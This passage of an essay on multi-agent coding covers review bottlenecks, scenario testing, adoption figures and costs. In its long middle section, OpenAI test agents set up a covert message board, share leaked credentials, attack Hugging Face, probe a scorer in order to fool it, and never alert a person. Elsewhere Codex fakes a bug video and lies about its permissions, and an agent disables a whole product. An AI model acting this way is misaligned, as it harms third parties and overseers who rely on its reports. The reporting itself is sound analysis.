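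agents. With the same figures and an eight-hour day, that comes to eight agents, and the reader has no time left to give them any work. Stripe's practice of having two engineers look at each change would cut it to four. Faster agents don't raise the limit. An agent that opens six pull requests a day uses up twice as much reading time as one that opens three.

Stripe can manage this because it has a large engineering staff. If two people each spend 20 minutes reading a pull request, 1,300 pull requests a week take about 870 hours, the full-time work of 22 people. That is very little for each engineer if hundreds of them share it. Groth, who calls himself the bottleneck, works alone and has nobody to share the reading with.

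One person can already produce more code than one colleague could read. Will Larson reports in *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) that he merged 170 pull requests in his best seven days, 153 of them written on an internal cloud harness at his company, Imprint. Reading each for 20 minutes would take 57 hours. Willison (2026), in *agentic-engineering*, quotes Anthropic as saying it merged over 30,000 changes a day in September, up from about 2,500 in May. At 20 minutes per change, that would take 1,250 people reading eight hours a day.

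The 20 minutes is a guess. A spelling correction takes seconds and a new payment method might take a day. But even at five minutes each, one person could read the work of only 32 agents.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's systems. In July 2025 it set up a team of Justin McCarthy, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, who were not to write any code by hand. McCarthy (2026) adds in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that people must not review code either. Dan Shapiro ranks ways of programming with AI by how much they leave to the machine. He calls this level the Dark Factory, after factories where robots work with the lights off.

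The team needed another way to find out whether the software worked. Tests written by the agents weren't enough, because an agent can write a test that always passes. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team writes scenarios, which are stories about what a user wants to do from start to finish. The team often stores them where the coding agents can't see them. Researchers who train AI models hold back some of their data for the same reason.

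For example, a scenario might say that a new employee asks on Slack for access to the budget spreadsheet, her manager approves, and she can then open the budget but not the payroll file. A simulated employee acts this out, and a language model judges the result. The team measures what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

They use a fraction instead of pass or fail because much of their software contains language models and may behave differently each time it runs.

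Testing this on the real Slack thousands of times would be slow and might get the company's account blocked, so StrongDM's agents built imitations of six services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. They worked mostly from the services' public documentation. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* reports that the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the imitations. Taylor, who created them, had the agents aim for full compatibility with the programs developers normally use to connect to each service. When Willison visited the team in October 2025, three months after it formed, it was already running the imitations with a swarm of simulated testers.

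The number of runs is an advantage over a human reader. Suppose a fault shows up once in 10,000 runs. A thousand runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing it, but 30,000 runs, which take ten hours at 3,000 an hour, have a 95% chance. Somebody reading the code for 20 minutes could easily miss it.

But those odds apply only if the scenarios include the circumstances that cause the fault. This is security software, so attackers will look for circumstances that nobody thought of. The satisfaction score is also an average, which treats all failures alike. A score of 99.9% would be excellent if the remaining runs ended with a badly worded message, but alarming if they gave a stranger the payroll file. The team may well look at such serious failures separately.

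The imitations can also be wrong. Amazon's agents could check every test on the real AWS. A program that connects to Okta, however, shows only how to send requests and read replies, and may reveal little about how Okta behaves in unusual cases. If one agent misunderstands Okta while building the imitation, and another makes the same mistake in StrongDM's product, the scenario will pass despite the error.

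Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a company making security software has decided to treat human review as an obstacle instead of a safeguard. The objection is fair but incomplete, because human reviewers also miss security holes, and a company could compare the two methods by counting the holes each one misses. Willison's account gives no such count. He calls StrongDM's approach a glimpse of one possible future, but he is much less keen on it if it requires the $1,000 of tokens per engineer per day that McCarthy recommends.

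### Spawn's hourly releases

Spawn makes an online game that players can change by asking for things. Willison asked for a castle and then a dragon, and flew the dragon around the castle. In an account that Willison quotes, Jacob Sansbury says Spawn's agents change the live code directly and release it every hour. About 60% of their work starts with a feature request, an error, something odd in the logs, or a bug report from Savi, the AI character that players talk to.

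If a player runs into a bug, Savi reports it. An agent decides whether to fix it, leave it alone, or treat it as a design question that needs a decision. The player usually gets a fix within an hour, along with a message in the same chat. The company treats an hour without a release as an emergency of the highest severity. Sansbury says the company releases so often because an agent can keep track of only a few hours of work, and frequent releases help it stay coherent.

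Spawn does much of its checking after release. Agents watch for errors, and the company can undo a broken change in 30 seconds. It also breaks things on purpose to test the recovery. This is reasonable for a game, where a bad hour might mean that a player loses something in the game. It would suit Stripe much less, because Stripe processes more than $1 trillion a year, or nearly $1 million every 30 seconds, and undoing a code change doesn't bring back money sent to the wrong account. The 30 seconds also begin only when a person or agent notices the problem.

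The company spends over $3 million a month on tokens, 30 times its payroll. That puts payroll at about $100,000 a month, enough for six people earning $200,000 a year each. Six people couldn't read much of what agents write for $3 million a month. Sansbury credits Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with making this way of working possible, and says that Opus 5.5 isn't quite good enough for it.

He also gives an example of what can go wrong. Spawn had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, apply the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working. Astra had disabled every feature and marked each one to be turned on again after the fixes.

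Astra turned off the whole product. A reviewer who saw it turn off only one dangerous feature until somebody repaired it might well approve the change, since that is ordinary good practice. A test that looked only for security holes would also have passed, since nobody can attack a feature that is off. A person who opened the game, or a scenario in which a player asks for a dragon, would have caught the problem at once.

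Steve Yegge, whose agents work on another online game, Wyvern, has had a harder time and now tells people to slow down. In *Fragments*, Martin Fowler (2026), who writes about software design, quotes a post in which Yegge warns that "everything starts breaking around you" if you don't hold AI to human speeds. Yegge has about a dozen people working with his agents and a few hundred active players who get along well, but introducing AI has still been very rocky. Fowler agrees that agents should go no faster than people can govern them, although he expects that speed to rise as people learn.

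Yegge's warning may be right even though Sansbury succeeded. Spawn changes whenever its players ask, while Wyvern has long-time players who presumably like it roughly as it is. Automated tests can't do much to catch a change that works as intended but annoys players.

### Luu's case for testing over review

Dan Luu makes the best argument against reviewing everything, based on a company that had no coding agents. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) describes his first ten years of work at Centaur, which designed processors. Its engineers reviewed a colleague's code only when somebody wanted a second opinion on something tricky, yet they released fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

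Centaur had about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and roughly 1,000 machines that ran tests day and night. About a fifth of the machines repeated tests that had found bugs, and the rest generated new tests. Luu estimates that 55% of the company's effort went into testing.

The new tests were randomly generated. To test a payment program this way, a programmer would write a rule, for example that refunds can never exceed the original charge. The computer would then generate millions of sequences of charges, refunds and cancellations and check whether any of them breaks the rule. A test written by hand usually covers one sequence, and the programmer learns almost nothing new by running it again on the same code. Luu thinks running a thousand different tests is much more likely to find a bug than running the same test a thousand times.

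He has little patience with companies that say they have too many users to give up review. By his rough estimate, they release bugs at perhaps a thousand times Centaur's rate per engineer, and he argues that review with that result isn't much of a safeguard. When people tell him that methods from chip design won't work for their type of software, he tries them on it, and he says they have worked every time. Two programmers who took up his approach found bugs in their own code, the three big web browsers and the HTML specification.

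I would expect agents to make all this easy, but according to Luu they are bad at it.<br>

The tests that models write by default are poor. Em Chu, a compiler engineer whom Luu quotes, finds them just "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". When Luu asks a model for a program that generates random tests, the program often finds serious bugs within minutes but misses basic cases that a person in a hurry would have included. Somebody has to tell the model what to vary and how to combine the variations. Luu hasn't managed to build a system of agents that keeps improving software without feedback from a person or from real use.

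Luu also gives a cautionary example from 2025, involving a model that is now old. He asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex named several changes that couldn't be responsible, then one that could, and said it had confirmed this with a test. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the full system. Codex falsely claimed that it didn't have permission and offered a video from a simpler test browser. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried it by hand anyway and discovered that Codex had built an artificial setup to fake the bug.

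Luu caught the fake video by running the software, which fits his preference for testing. But the video was supposed to be a test result, so evidence from an agent is only as reliable as the setup that produced it. Stripe avoids part of this problem because ordinary code, not the minion, starts the tests. Luu now has independent agents check each reported bug, some with instructions to be contrarian, and finds that this substantially reduces false reports.

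Unlike a company full of agents, Centaur had designers who wrote the code themselves, so at least one person understood each part even without review. Half the technical staff worked as testers, a share almost no software company can match. Luu is comfortable releasing agents' code without review if it is tested heavily enough, but his current employer still has people review the fixes from his system, which turns customers' complaints into pull requests. So far they know of no false positives.

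### Making review cheaper

Companies that keep human review can try to reduce how much of it each change needs, for example by keeping the code simple. In an experiment that Fowler summarises, Marcus Borg of CodeScene had five agents review and fix each of 465 pull requests from 246 open-source projects, using three language models. CodeScene sells a tool that scores code health, roughly how easy the code is to understand and change. The costs of a typical unhealthy pull request (scoring 2.8) and a typical healthy one (9.7) differed by 22% to 35%. Long, tangled functions and complicated conditions were among the main causes.

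The experiment measured agents' costs, not people's time, and CodeScene has a stake in the result. Harder problems may lead to more complicated code, so tidying the code might not eliminate the whole difference in cost. If messy code slowed people down by the same percentage, the 100 hours of daily reading would grow to between 122 and 135, but the number of pull requests would still matter far more than their quality.

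Another option is to have agents review the code first. In a passage that Willison reposted, Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang say that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. They think that asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise way of asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. But Anthropic found that adversarial review, where a model looks for flaws, could be short-sighted, and skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of a system to handle hypothetical problems.

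If agents can also sort changes by risk, people can read just the dangerous ones. Reading a tenth of the 300 pull requests would take 10 hours a day instead of 100. But if five of the 300 are dangerous and the sorting catches 90% of them, a dangerous change gets through unread about every two days. Whether that's acceptable depends on what the software does and how good the remaining tests are.

Larson's account suggests two precautions that take less work. He used a harness on his own laptop for 17 of his 170 pull requests, the ones that needed a feel for how users would experience them, and did the rest in the cloud. About 150 went into Imprint's live systems automatically, but that didn't necessarily release them to users. A company can install new code with the feature switched off, then turn it on for a few people and watch for problems. This gives reviewers more time, though someone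 still has to decide when to turn the feature on.

### Reasons to keep writing code

Reviewers have to understand the code they check, and many of them learned to do so by writing code. Stripe's code base runs to hundreds of millions of lines and is full of home-made libraries that no model has seen in training. Gray writes that people need sophisticated mental models of it to make changes that work. An engineer who has spent years learning the code base can quickly spot a mistake by a minion, one of Stripe's coding agents, but someone who joined last month and has only ever approved minions' work may not.

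Loren Stewart, an engineer at the media company Every, has felt some of this loss. In *What Karl Marx Would Say About My Coding Agents* (Stewart, 2026), he describes a code factory he had been perfecting for a couple of months. He works out a plan with a model, checks it, and has another agent review it. The factory then splits the plan into pieces that agents can build in parallel. It accepts their changes only after they pass automatic checks and a separate agent approves them. He can go about his day and come back to a new feature or a whole app, which may be better than what he would have written.

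But he no longer goes through the trial and error that taught him things and made the work satisfying. He discusses Karl Marx's theory of alienation, in which workers become estranged from their work and what they make, and considers when to automate, when to supervise and when to write the code himself. A company may not care whether he enjoys the work, but it should care about the lost learning, because he still has to judge the plans, and he developed that judgement by doing work that the factory now does.

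McKenzie would presumably reply that a programmer's advantage over an agent in skill, speed or knowledge of the project may not last. He could easily be right about skill and speed. He is less likely to be right about knowledge of the project, since nobody writes all of it down. The advantage will also fade faster if programmers follow his advice, because people who stop working in the code will gradually forget it.

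McKenzie opens the essay by joking that doctors who manage doctors are still doctors, while engineers who manage engineers become managers or founders. Many senior doctors still see patients, and programmers could likewise build an occasional feature by hand, preferably in the part of the system they are responsible for reviewing. A firm like Stripe could test whether this is worth the time by comparing how many faults its engineers miss in code they have worked on with how many they miss in code they know only from agents' pull requests.

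## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

A company that runs many agents has to keep track of what they do as well as the code they write. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. On Kalzumeus Software, McKenzie links to an investigation of the attack and guesses that AI companies may be holding back multiagent products because swarms of agents acting on customers' systems sound "a bit fraught" for now.

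The investigation is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one person from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts. METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August.

### How separate agents became a team

OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and turned off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on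 GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal store of software packages, so it left a note there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had set these agents up to run in parallel without communicating, but they turned themselves into a multiagent system.

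### What communication added

Suppose each of *n* agents has a probability *p* of making some useful discovery. If they can't communicate, about *pn* of them will have it. If they share everything, one discovery is enough, and the chance that they all get it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the discovery, about one of them would make it. If the agents shared a message board, there would be a 70% chance that all 1,200 got it. With a hundred agents, the most McKenzie says Grimm can comfortably run, the chance that they all got it would be about 10%.

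The real agents shared discoveries in a similar way. Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. The attack started when a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds of others later joined.

The board also let work continue after an agent's budget ran out. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself to PHASEONE10841. It had the same task and a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent delegated the work, much as McKenzie advises people to, and sent out hundreds of assignments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls it "the new boss", which overstates its control. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of the board's assignments while it was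 active, and other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they were already disqualified, because some experiments were likely to ruin the volunteer's own task. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result could help hundreds of others, and the first agent seems to have given in. A lone agent would have had no reason to run some of these experiments, because it would have stopped before it could use the result.

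The agents made up rules for sharing things, such as a HOLD on a file or a veto on a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while the agent in charge of it was silent. Another agent, which had a copy, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. But one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for anyone to veto a risky plan, and another found that somebody had changed its work despite its HOLD. Pairs of coding agents had much the same problems in the experiments on shared code.

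Although the agents were organised, they spent days on a problem that didn't exist. They could work out the flags within hours, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Their shared board probably helped spread the mistake, since agents that joined later heard about the check from the others. METR says it's difficult to know how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

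### The attack and its motive

On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online and shared them with the others. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects the next day to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They worked partly from software that another company's customer was running in the cloud, which Hugging Face called an "attack launchpad", according to Fortune (2026).

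Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including the eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these classifications closely, and the motives overlap. Still, METR's explanation fits better, because many agents already knew how to get their flags and were sure their tasks had no legitimate solution.

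### No agent told a person

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning but added "peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some of the agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to do it, and one observed that there was "No user" to notify. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating it as the authority. The journalist Ezra Klein, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and Martin Fowler have all discussed the agents' failure to alert anyone.

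A company could give every agent a simple way to report problems to a named person. That would help an agent that can't find anyone to tell, but probably not one that thinks reporting is somebody else's job, so the company would also need to include reporting in each agent's instructions. Zehentleitner's rule that only he could approve access to real users' data addresses the related danger that agents will treat each other's permission as enough.

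METR may have missed some attempts to raise the alarm, or some worse behaviour. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report.

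### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before they connected their agents to Hugging Face:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
| :- | :- | :- |
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents continued to communicate in later runs |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents with a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
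| 5 July | A crash of the package store after heavy use by agents, and signs that someone had tampered with it | Staff replaced the store, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

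So people had seen agents using a message board weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood how significant this was. The agents wrote about 63,000 messages on the July board in about five days, not counting files. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 175 hours, so nobody could have followed the board by reading it.

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". According to OpenAI's own chronology, agents set up message boards in May, June and July, so their communication is hard to call an outlier, though the attack on another company was much more unusual.

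### OpenAI's response and the lawsuit

OpenAI shut down the research model and the models derived from it, and stopped using ExploitGym. It is restricting its research agents' network access and extending the automatic monitoring of their reasoning to training and tests. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI designed it after learning what to look for, and in June its staff received an alert and let the test continue.

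California sued OpenAI on 16 November, eight days before McKenzie published his essay. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### What carries over to a coding team

Most coding teams work under very different conditions from this test. Their agents aren't told to break into software, and can usually tell a programmer when a task can't be done. Few companies run a thousand agents at once. In early experiments, OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and harness from its products made agents in ExploitGym over a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task. OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards, but a reduction is believable.

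The shared channel is a risk for ordinary teams too. Agents can leave each other messages anywhere one can write and another can read, including a code base, a task list or a folder on a devbox. A company that runs parallel agents can't assume they will stay separate just because it hasn't given them a messaging tool. An official channel is easier to monitor, but it needs to show who sent each message. On OpenAI's board, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

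Shared credentials make a channel more dangerous. If ten agents each have the password to a different system, there are ten combinations of agent and system to worry about, but that rises to a hundred if they post the passwords where all ten can read them. Agents running under one user account on a devbox may not need to post them, because they can usually read the same files. It's safer to give each agent only the access its task requires, and to make that access expire when the task ends. This makes it harder to start ten agents with a text message, unless the orchestrator can set up the permissions itself.

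A company with a hundred agents would also have more messages than anyone could read. If each agent sent five an hour, reading one hour's messages at ten seconds each would take a person about 83 minutes. Automatic monitors can pick out the worrying ones, but somebody still has to understand an alert and have the authority to stop the agents.

Impossible tasks are easier to deal with. Stripe limits each minion to two rounds of tests, probably mainly to save time and money, but the limit also gives an agent less opportunity to look for a way to cheat.

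### Whether the attack held products back

McKenzie's suggestion that AI companies delayed multiagent products because of the attack is one of three guesses, and he gives no evidence about anyone's motives. The timing mostly counts against it, because Anthropic turned on messaging between Claude Code sessions in the first week of August, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. OpenAI writes in its report that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic", and that it trains its leading models to work together through an official tool.

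The same report does give companies a good reason to be careful. OpenAI believes that its models learned to cooperate while training with that tool, then began improvising channels when they didn't have it. Training sometimes rewarded this, and the more serious cases became more common as training went on. OpenAI now plans to train and test its models to resist harmful messages from sources they can't verify. It also stopped work on a research model trained in multiagent collaboration. It never planned to sell that model, but stopping could have slowed later products. These steps are compatible with McKenzie's guess, but a company could take all of them and still release multiagent tools as fast as it could build them.

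## How many companies work this way, and what it costs

McKenzie forecasts that multiagent coding will shake the software industry, and then knowledge work in general. By September 2026, agents were drafting at least two fifths of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. But in June, about two thirds of OpenAI Codex users never ran two agents at once. Keeping several agents busy all day still seems mostly limited to AI companies and a few rich or very keen firms. At list prices, doing this can cost more than employing the programmer.

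### Agents' share of pull requests

In *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, Rojas (2026) reports the main figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity on its site. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the real share is higher.

The agents' actual share of pull requests may be a lot higher. Detected agents opened 110 million in September, about six times the roughly 18 million they opened in March. The number of other pull requests must then have been about 90 million in March and, if the detected agents' share in September was between 40% and 45%, about 135 to 165 million that month. People probably didn't start writing 50% more by hand in six months, so undetected agents likely account for some of the increase.

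Gergely Orosz gave a higher figure in his October keynote, *The state of the tech industry in 2026*. According to Van Eyck's (2026) summary in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*, agents' pull requests on GitHub grew ninefold in eight months and overtook people's in August. That is hard to reconcile with GitHub's own figure for September, since GitHub would be unlikely to announce "more than 40%" if agents had passed 50%. Orosz may have used a different definition, and the figures depend heavily on the definition used.

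Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has data on 276,000 engineers at more than 1,300 companies. It counts a pull request as an agent's if an agent opened it or made any of its commits. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* samples public pull requests and looks for marks that agents leave in them. The lowest figure comes from *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which counts only commits that declare AI involvement. It covers 5,682 code bases behind the open-source packages that other software depends on most.

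| Source | What it counts | Period | Agents' share |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GitHub | Pull requests with a detectable agent's first draft | September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Jellyfish | Pull requests at the companies that use agents most | August 2026 report | 48% |
| Amplifying | Sampled public pull requests with an agent's mark | To 27 September 2026 | 32.5% |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits that declare AI help | January to June 2026 | 4.13% |

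The last figure is rising too, from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Some maintainers of these packages may use agents without declaring it, but maintainers also have good reason to be slow to adopt them, because a mistake in a package that much of the internet depends on does more damage than a mistake in a new app.

None of these figures measures how many people or companies use agents heavily. Oskar Groth's app Sensei merged 662 pull requests in five days. At that rate, about 28,000 people like him could have opened all 110 million of September's agent pull requests. The real number of users is surely much larger, but a small group can clearly have a large effect on the total.

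### How many people run several at once

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing McKenzie's forecast because it measures how many agents each person ran at once. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and their data come from Codex. They counted agents as concurrent if the agents worked in different threads and overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

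In the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4% of Codex users at organisations other than OpenAI and 63.9% of users with personal accounts never ran two agents at once. Most of the rest never ran more than two. By contrast, only 10.7% of OpenAI's own staff stuck to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

Only 17.3% of the people at organisations who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks had used Codex. Together with the 67.4%, this means that fewer than 6% of the whole group could have run two agents at once that week. Many of these people don't program, so the share among programmers must be higher.

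These numbers are half a year old, and Codex use has grown a lot since. They also predate the update that let Codex threads message one another, so they count people running agents in parallel. Even the 28.6% at OpenAI may not have been doing multiagent coding in McKenzie's sense. I know of no comparable count for Claude Code.

Spending data suggest the same thing. Van Eyck cites a median of $12 per seat (presumably a month) from the *State of AI Report 2026* and calls that amount "autocomplete money, not software factory money". His conclusion that most of the industry barely uses these tools goes too far, because he also cites Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of about 30,000 respondents, in which 55% of developers used AI for at least two hours a day. A programmer can easily do that with a cheap subscription and one agent. Jellyfish puts spending by its top users at $813 a month, nearly 70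 times the median per seat.

Large companies have particular trouble working this way. Fowler heard at a conference in October that corporations were using little of what they had bought, as if they had a Swiss Army knife and were "only using the toothpick". He thinks many of their reasons are decent, since stopping a factory is worse than taking down a website, and many firms' data isn't ready for agents to use.

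### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's research staff are probably the best-documented heavy users of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. That figure was near zero in February and about $150 in June, according to a chart that Willison describes. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. The median had by then reached $2,400 a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the top tenth of researchers used at least $23,000. A rise from $600 to $2,400 in two months is a doubling every month, the same rate as in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

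In August, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, or three agents each during office hours. McKenzie managed about three in a terminal before he saw Grimm. Some researchers run far more. The average must have risen by October, but not necessarily as much as spending, which OpenAI says rose partly because of a shift to more expensive models.

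The agents' success varied a lot with the job:

| Work given to the agents | Finished without human help |
| :- | :- |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25%, August to mid-October |

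OpenAI estimated all of these figures and warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers learned to do the tasks that agents had no hope of completing themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved.

These rates matter for McKenzie's argument about management. Suppose a researcher hands out ten tasks that would take three hours each by hand, and every task an agent can't finish alone needs half an hour of help. If agents finish 46% of the tasks alone, the researcher spends 2.7 hours helping and gets 30 hours of work done. That is a very good use of the researcher's time, provided that half an hour of help is enough to rescue a failing task. For monitoring training runs, the same ten tasks would need about one hour of help, and for serving code nearly four. So the number of agents one person can manage could differ almost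 fourfold between two jobs at the same company.

### What would repay the bill

At $2,400 a day, 230 working days cost $552,000 a year. To see what that has to buy, assume that a person's work is worth what the employer pays for it, including taxes and benefits. If the AI costs *C* a year and the person costs *W*, the AI pays for itself when it raises the person's output by at least

g = C / W

| AI use per person | Cost a year | Gain needed if the person costs $200,000 | Gain needed if the person costs $1 million |
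| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Median seat, $12 a month | $144 | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Jellyfish's top users, $813 a month | $9,756 | 5% | 1% |
| OpenAI's median researcher in August | $138,000 | 69% | 14% |
| OpenAI's median researcher in October | $552,000 | 276% | 55% |
| OpenAI's 90th percentile in October | $5.29 million | 2,645% | 529% |

The price of a seat hardly matters for an ordinary programmer, and even Jellyfish's heaviest spenders need only a 5% gain in output to break even. An employer who paid for as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses would need nearly four times the output from the same programmer. Situational Awareness spends about $600,000 per employee on Claude, which puts it in roughly that position, but a good idea at a hedge fund can be worth far more than anyone's salary.

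The formula is weak for a company like Spawn, where agents do most of the work. Spawn spends 30 times its payroll on tokens, so by the formula its staff would need to become 31 times as productive. It makes more sense to compare the bill with what the game earns.

OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and The Rundown AI notes that the company hasn't disclosed what running them costs. An outside company has to pay much closer to the full $552,000.

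OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If six people with agents can do what ten could do without them, each produces about 67% more. That gain would be worth at least $552,000 a year for anyone who costs their employer more than about $830,000. That may well include many AI researchers but very few other programmers. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers don't pay for the tokens.

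Lower prices would help. If the same work cost half as much, the programmer on $200,000 would need a gain of 138%, and at a tenth of the price only 28%. But spending by OpenAI's median researcher rose 62% from September to October. At that rate, extra use would cancel out a 50% price cut in about six weeks. Prices can also rise. In June, theahura (2026) complained in *Agentics / Tech Things* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both raising their API prices and limiting use on subscriptions. A company would do better to set a budget and let the number of agents change with the price.

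### Code written and software delivered

All this assumes that somebody can measure the gain. The easy measures have gone up. GitHub users merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September, compared with 402 million two years earlier. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

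DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* finds that the median pull request also grew, from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. DX takes this as a sign that models write more lines than people for the same job. If so, counting lines would exaggerate the gain, and counting pull requests would miss some of the extra code people have to read. Agents' code in open-source projects also tends to be rewritten more than people's code.

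The most relevant figures on large bills come from Jellyfish, which sorted developers into ten groups by weekly token use and compared how many pull requests they merged. Heavier users merged more, but the increase levelled off towards the top, where each pull request used more tokens. The comparison can't show cause, since the heaviest users may take on harder work. Still, the levelling off is what one would expect if the tenth agent adds less than the second.

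Review is one likely reason for the gap between code and delivered software. Orosz thinks review has largely become a rubber stamp now that there is five to ten times as much code to check. Few companies in Jellyfish's data have openly dropped human review. At the median company, only 0.7% of merged pull requests had comments or reviews from AI tools and none from a person. If Orosz is right, a human name on a review is becoming weaker evidence that someone checked the code. Johnston and colleagues also cite *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which finds that large gains on individual tasks may carry over only partly into finished software because people still have to do the later steps.

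Programmers can misjudge how much AI tools speed them up. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date. People's ability to judge their own speed has probably not improved as much, which is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's survey and with McKenzie's delight in Grimm.

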